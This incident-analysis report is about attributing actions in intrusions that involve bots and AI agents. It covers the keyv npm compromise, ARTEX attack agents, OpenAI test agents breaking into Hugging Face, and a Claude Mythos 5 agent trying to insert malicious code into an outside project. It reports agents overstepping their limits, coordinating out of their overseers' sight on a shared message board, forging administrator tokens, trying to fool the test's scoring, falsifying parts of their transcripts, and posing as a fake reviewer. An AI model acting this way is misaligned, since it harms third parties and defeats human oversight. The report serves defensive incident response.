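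Two explanations remain for how a signed commit could display Claude's name, though no source reports either in the keyv campaign. The attacker could have added a co-author trailer to the commit message, since GitHub builds its list of a commit's authors from the author field and any such trailers. GitHub's signing could also have failed. iter.ca's *Forging signed commits on GitHub* describes an earlier bug in an internal interface that let the blogger obtain signed commits in any user's name.

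The sequence of events suggests that the attacker used a workflow's token to commit as github-actions[bot]. At 09:02 UTC, an unsigned commit added the malware and a test that would run it. The maintainer's account opened a pull request about a minute later, and the signed commits followed within about another minute. GitHub gives every workflow run a temporary token, and a workflow that uses it acts as github-actions[bot]. The test probably ran in a workflow, which let the malware use the token. If so, the name on these commits was accurate, whereas Miasma had only put a similar name in a text field.

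Activity from the maintainer's own account is harder to attribute. At 09:08, the account posted a warning that automated commits had added unexpected files and asked people not to merge or publish anything. A few minutes later, someone reset the release branch, which removed the visible files but kept the malware intended for the npm package. The malicious version appeared on npm at 09:35. The maintainer may have been using the account at the same time as the attacker, or the attacker may have written the warning as cover. The account name is the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to compare the tokens and network addresses behind each action.

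npm can publish an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow built a package and from which commit. The malicious keyv release had a valid attestation because the project's official workflow had built it from source code that already contained the malware. As with the "Verified" label, the signature correctly identified the system that produced the result but was not evidence that the maintainer had approved it.

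### Real bot identities in an attacker's hands

An investigator can expose a forged name by comparing it with the account that pushed the commit. This doesn't work when an attacker controls the bot's real identity, because the name and the account match. Reports on the April 2026 compromise at the software company SAP describe attackers using a Claude integration. If so, a record naming Claude would have given the correct identity without showing who was directing it. Deepspecter also found a compromised build bot whose account belongs to SAP's GitHub organisation. This supports the claim that attackers took over a real bot, but doesn't confirm that they used a Claude integration.

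Attackers have done the same with applications in company systems. ARTEX is an open-source tool in which AI agents try to break into a system after a person gives them a goal. It is meant for authorised security testing, but criminals and state-backed groups have adopted it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) summarises a case that Microsoft described in November. An attacker's agent searched GitHub for client secrets, which are passwords that applications use to sign in, and within five minutes it was taking data from the Azure Key Vault where a company stored its other secrets. The agent had signed in as a service principal, Microsoft's term for an application's account in a customer's system, so the log would name a legitimate application.

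In a larger case from October, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, a group that used ARTEX had stolen the credentials of several applications made by ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems as those applications. It also made more than 151,000 guesses at people's passwords, all of which failed. The application credentials needed no person to sign in, so there was no second login step to stop the agents.

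The applications' names were genuine, but they behaved abnormally. The agents signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes from one range of addresses. They worked through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and in one system an application gave itself the highest administrator role, which few applications have a reason to do. An identity with a narrow job therefore helps with detection even after someone has stolen it.

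Microsoft considers ARTEX easy to notice because it sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and moves between stages of an attack at machine speed, Help Net Security reports. Speed alone will become a weaker signal as more companies use their own agents, which also work at machine speed. Attackers can also change their network addresses and client names. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that future tools may be built to be less conspicuous.

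### Removing the malware before revoking the token

After most thefts, a responder should revoke the stolen token immediately. The keyv malware could punish this. It was able to install a monitor on the victim's computer that used the stolen token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor would run a command supplied by the attacker. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, notes that nobody can know in advance what the command would do, since the attacker can change it, and recommends this order:

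1. Disconnect the infected machine from the network, but leave it switched on.
2. Copy the evidence, because the monitor deletes itself after about 24 hours.
3. Remove the monitor and the rest of the malware.
4. Revoke the stolen credentials.
5. Check what the attacker did with them.

Disconnecting the machine is safe because the monitor reacts to a rejection from GitHub, which an offline machine can't receive. Wiz found that the attacker switched the monitor on selectively, so many infected machines may not have had one, but a responder still has to check each machine for it.

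This order has a drawback that Marinho doesn't discuss. Disconnecting a laptop doesn't disable copies of the token that the attacker already has, and Miasma wrote to five repositories in less than a minute. By Marinho's reasoning, a team could revoke the token as soon as every infected machine is offline, then remove the monitor before reconnecting any of them. This would stop the attacker sooner, but an overlooked machine could still run the command. Removing the monitor first is the safer default unless the attacker is actively using the token.

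Revoking one token may not be enough either. Each time a developer signs in to GitHub's command-line tool, including on a new machine, GitHub creates another token under the same authorisation for that tool. SafeDep points out that revoking one token leaves the rest working, and advises developers to revoke the whole authorisation. Service principals need a similar check. In the October attacks, the agents added new secrets that would not expire until 2028, so a company that replaced only the stolen secret would have left the new ones working.

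The responder then has to find everything the attacker changed. A search for the token's hash is the best start, but it must cover API requests as well as pushes. In Florescu's case, a search of Git operations alone would have returned nothing. Old tokens are also hard to trace from an individual's own log. Durbin (2024), reporting on a leaked administrator token at PyPI, the Python package index, could not date one event exactly because GitHub's account security log went back only 90 days. The log also did not retain the token's permissions. Attackers used Florescu's token 137 days after he created it, so he would probably have needed GitHub's help even with access to his account.

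Push times can reveal writes made with a token that nobody has identified yet. The responder lists every push and API write during the attack, whatever name is on the commits, and compares the accounts that made them with the people and bots that should have been working then. Git's own date filters will miss backdated commits because they rely on the dates in the commits. Searching by name is still a worthwhile extra check, since it takes seconds and would have found half of Florescu's forged commits.

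Cleaning up the repositories can destroy evidence. In his first post, Florescu planned to undo the malicious commits with new ones, so that the attack would stay visible in the history. He later decided to remove them from the branches, because otherwise anyone could still download the malware from the old commits. He first saved a full copy of a repository in a form that could not run the malware, and gave GitHub the identifiers of the malicious commits so it could delete them from its servers. Other investigators need those identifiers too, because the copy and the platform's log may soon be the only records of what the attacker did.

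Florescu now requires signed commits on his repositories. On protected branches, this would have stopped all ten forged commits he found, but not the August commits by github-actions[bot], which GitHub itself had signed.

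## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: shared and stolen credentials

The makers of these worms picked names that would look harmless in a commit history. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents also acted under other names, mostly because those were the credentials they could find. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI had already caught agents misusing one of its internal services but did not know that any of them had attacked another company. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

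The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
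| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds an unauthorised account in its internal package service and takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
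| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it. |

### One account for many agents

OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own isolated container, without direct internet access. To install software, the agents used Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many test runs shared the same Artifactory credential, so the service's log would show the same account whichever of their agents made a request.

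In May, agents began leaving files in Artifactory to ask one another for data they were missing, and the files grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not have to break into anything to use it, because the shared credential already let them write files. Two invented log entries show how such an exchange might look:

```
time                     account        action  file
2026-06-27 09:14:02 UTC  research-pull  write   notes/request-17.txt
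2026-06-27 09:31:40 UTC  research-pull  read    notes/request-17.txt
```

This could be one program reading back its own file. If each run had its own identity, the log might show run-4471 writing the file and run-9020 reading it. Since the runs were supposed to be isolated, a simple rule could then have raised an alarm whenever one run read another's file. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution of the models' network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address, so the shared credential undermined one of the company's aims.

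On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights in Artifactory and created two administrator accounts nine minutes apart, "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78". The log would record anything done with the accounts under those names. An unauthorized account is easier to spot than misuse of a shared one, because it won't be on the staff's list of accounts they set up. But OpenAI discovered the problem only after the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. The names also don't show which agent was using an account at a given time, since the agents passed credentials to one another on the message board.

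OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new test runs. Agents still used parts of the rebuilt service anonymously, which is even harder to attribute than use of a shared account. By 8 July they had a new message board, this time made of folder names.

### The names in Hugging Face's records

The agents used several kinds of identity against Hugging Face. The table shows the name that each would normally leave in a log.

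| What the agents used | Name in the log | What the name hides |
|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face user's exposed token | That user | Someone else had the token |
| A credential of one of Hugging Face's own programs or servers | That program or server | An outsider was giving the orders |
| A key for the company's private network | A new device labelled as build automation | The device was not Hugging Face's |
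| A token forged with a stolen signing key | Whatever identity the forger put in the token | Hugging Face never issued it |
| A GitHub App's token | The app's bot name | The app's owner had not started the work |

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the tokens on the message board. Any agent that read the board could then upload data as one of those users. A single user's history might contain the user's own work and the work of several agents running on two different models. Hugging Face's disclosure advised users to replace their tokens and review their recent activity, but a user who found a strange upload couldn't have told who made it.

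On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI research job used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins on 9 July, so some users would have had to search further back to find the May writes.

Network addresses were not much help either, because the agents sent requests through other companies' services, including a website screenshot service and a customer's container on Modal, a cloud platform. An investigator who traced a request to Modal would have found another victim of the same agents.

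Once inside, the agents used the credentials of Hugging Face's own software. One belonged to a connector that gave access to many of the company's clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that Hugging Face had used a single connector credential for all of them. Delinea, which sells software for managing such credentials, argues that sharing a credential destroys attribution because nobody can tell which cluster used it. This slightly overstates the problem, since Hugging Face did recognise the same pattern of access on each cluster the agents reached, but it needed evidence beyond the account name, as OpenAI did with Artifactory.

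The agents used the key to the private network to create identities in bulk. According to Delinea, they registered devices with it 181 times, and the network treated each device as part of Hugging Face's automated build system. In an inventory, these devices would have looked like the company's own machines, though the sudden increase in their number was suspicious.

A forged token is harder to recognise than a stolen one. The agents had copied a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so the tokens they made were technically valid. A company that keeps a list of every token it issues can search its logs for tokens not on the list. Delinea's conclusion that detection "has nothing to work with" is true only if an investigator looks at the token alone.

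Accounts differ on what data the agents reached with the forged tokens. According to Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's findings, the agents read only their own private datasets. OpenAI describes an agent using one of the tokens to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI's description is probably more complete here because the company had the agents' own records.

### The pull request from a GitHub App

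The agents also reached the private repositories where Hugging Face keeps its source code. They downloaded four of them. On 13 July they changed one, opened a draft pull request and triggered the repository's automated workflow. Nobody merged or released the change, and the branch no longer exists.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that the agents had obtained a token for a GitHub App. It let them write code, pull requests and issues, and read the results of workflows. The pull request and the audit log should both show the app's bot name. As with other hijacked bots, comparing the author with the account that pushed would find nothing wrong if the agents had also committed under that name, so a reviewer would have to notice that the bot was doing something it had no reason to do.

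GitHub keeps push events for seven days, so its record of a push on 13 July would have expired on 20 July, the day the companies made the connection. Hugging Face had already been investigating for several days and had time to save the log. A company that first heard of the intrusion from OpenAI that day would have had at most a few hours to do so.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system and states that the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to 16 July.

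OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests by accounts connected with Artifactory and did not mention Hugging Face. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym, then examined a customer's account on an outside storage service that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The agents had been using the account's leaked password or key to store stolen material there. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced.

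Three pieces of evidence then connected the cases:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- Hugging Face had come across the same storage account.

The credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because Hugging Face had announced a broad precautionary replacement of its secrets and might have replaced these two without knowing that anyone had stolen them. The storage account was also inconclusive, because its credentials were public and an unrelated attacker could have used them. The hostname pointed most directly to OpenAI, since an outsider would have had little reason to include an internal server's name. All three were very unlikely to occur together by coincidence, and the agents' records later confirmed the connection.

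Investigators found the link by comparing what the intruder had taken, where it had stored things and which server it had mentioned. None of these was the name of an agent. Companies can make part of this comparison without sending each other working passwords. If they hash the stolen credentials in the same way, matching hashes show that they have found the same secrets.

The hostname later helped researchers outside both companies. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they found pieces of code in the addresses of a public link-shortening service. One set of links contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. The researchers then reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched its own evidence, although it had not known about this list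 of links, which had been public for over two months.

Another group worked from two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the group listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them. The group used upload times and commit histories to reconstruct part of the intrusion command by command, but these records covered less than nine of the operation's roughly 108 hours. Public traces like these are useful for checking a company's account of an incident, but they don't replace its internal logs because they include only what the agents left in the open.

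### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, in some 6,280 groups. The agents had been working from the container on Modal, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it then worked out which commands the agents had run and matched them with records from its own servers and programming interface.

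The agents' logs showed what the agents had tried to do, and Hugging Face's logs showed what had reached its systems. In Hugging Face's logs alone, many of the actions would have been separate entries under the names of users and internal programs. The agents' logs came from a machine that the agents controlled, and Hugging Face would have had to trust those logs if it had none of its own.

The company used a language model to read the material in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

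The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Many of these only read data, and some took place on the outside container before the agents got in, so the figure is not a count of changes to the company's systems. According to Delinea, the agents spent about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

### Counting the agents

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Hugging Face could not tell from its own records how many there were, because several agents could use the same stolen credential and one agent could use many. Investigators learned the number only when they read records at OpenAI.

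OpenAI invited in staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the reasoning and actions of individual runs.

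The agents chose their own names for the board. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its test task. A later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE and assigned work to hundreds of others. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project and learned only on a later visit that it was an agent's name. An official run identifier on every message would have prevented this mistake.

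The counts are approximate. The data left out a small part of the agents' communication, and the investigators had so much data that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A log is weaker evidence if an agent can alter it. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

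The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred from its evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. The stolen files were consistent with both motives, so investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to choose between them.

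### Removing what the agents had created

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that models had started. These were all in OpenAI's own systems. At Hugging Face, the agents had mostly taken over existing identities, so its main task was to replace credentials and rebuild servers.

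Deleting the suspicious accounts was necessary but would not have been enough, because on 13 July agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Until that key was replaced, anyone who had it could create a new administrator token. Six days after the theft, agents running on a different internal model found the key, and code for forging tokens, in files that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

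OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the test environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. This response was much broader than revoking one bot's access, but the agents had shared so many credentials that revoking any single account would not have contained the problem.

### What an identity for each run would have changed

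Separate identities would have helped most inside OpenAI. On 27 June, responders knew that the suspicious activity came from ExploitGym and that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. With an identity for each run, they could also have listed the runs involved and stopped only those. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the main message board made up at most 6%, and staff may be more willing to stop that share of a test than all of it.

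Each run's credential could also have expired when the run ended, which would have limited how long another agent could use it. But the agents shared credentials with one another, and could have shared these too. The log would then have shown the run that shared its credential, not the one that used it. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to make each credential work only from its run's container.

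None of this would have put the right name in Hugging Face's logs. An agent with its own identity at OpenAI still appears as a Hugging Face user when it presents that user's token. Even at OpenAI, the separate names would have become unreliable once agents could forge administrator tokens. Logs can identify an agent by its account only if the agent can't use another one, so limits on what the agents could reach mattered more than the names on their accounts.

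Better attribution might not have changed the decision on 27 June either. Responders had traced the activity to the right test, and on-call staff advised against stopping it. On 5 July, OpenAI found an account that no employee had created, and two days later resumed cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. More precise logs are of limited use if the people who read them don't pass on what they find.

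Giving each run its own identity would not have settled who should answer for the intrusion. OpenAI owned the agents, and its staff had started the test, but no one there had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of its creator's control. The records establish that the agents were OpenAI's, but whether the company was reckless depends more on what its staff knew after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and what they did.

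### An agent that invented its own supporters

OpenAI's agents mostly used existing identities at Hugging Face, although Swarm traces reports that they also tried to build programs to get past the checks on sign-up pages. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created false identities. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's project. The agent wrongly believed this would help it complete a simulated break-in.

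The agent opened a pull request on GitHub that combined the malicious code with a real bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it and force-pushed a new version of the branch's history. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and it thanked that account from the first. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

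In this case GitHub's records would have been correct, since each account had done what the log showed, but the impression that two people were involved was false. A search for either name would not have connected the two accounts, so an investigator would have needed the agent's session log or evidence such as shared network addresses. This also limits what a project can infer from a comment by an unfamiliar account. GitHub bars an account from approving its own pull requests, but that rule doesn't prevent an agent from approving them through a second account.

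The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't show which model is more likely to misbehave, because most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent and the two models may not have had the same test conditions. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test.

Developers may be better placed than victims to discover such cases, because they have the agents' session logs. According to Delinea, Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of the Hugging Face incident and found that three Claude models had gained access to three organisations' production systems. Some methods were as simple as using weak passwords. In those cases, the victim's log would show an ordinary login by the account's owner.

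### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI plans to monitor accounts, permissions, network traffic and administrative actions in the same way across all its research systems. It is also adding sensors on individual machines to detect programs that gain unexpected privileges. These measures should make it easier to notice a new administrator account or a test run that starts using someone else's credentials.

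The company has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and aims to cover every model that can use tools. This gives investigators a record of a particular run even when the agent uses stolen credentials. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it was made with hindsight. Staff had also received a relevant alert two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue, so a new rule on how staff respond may matter more. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

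OpenAI is building a tool that can stop tests by type of workload, type of agent or task. Its published plan does not include a separate identity for each run. But the plan makes unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate an incident, and OpenAI's systems will have to tell runs apart to detect it.
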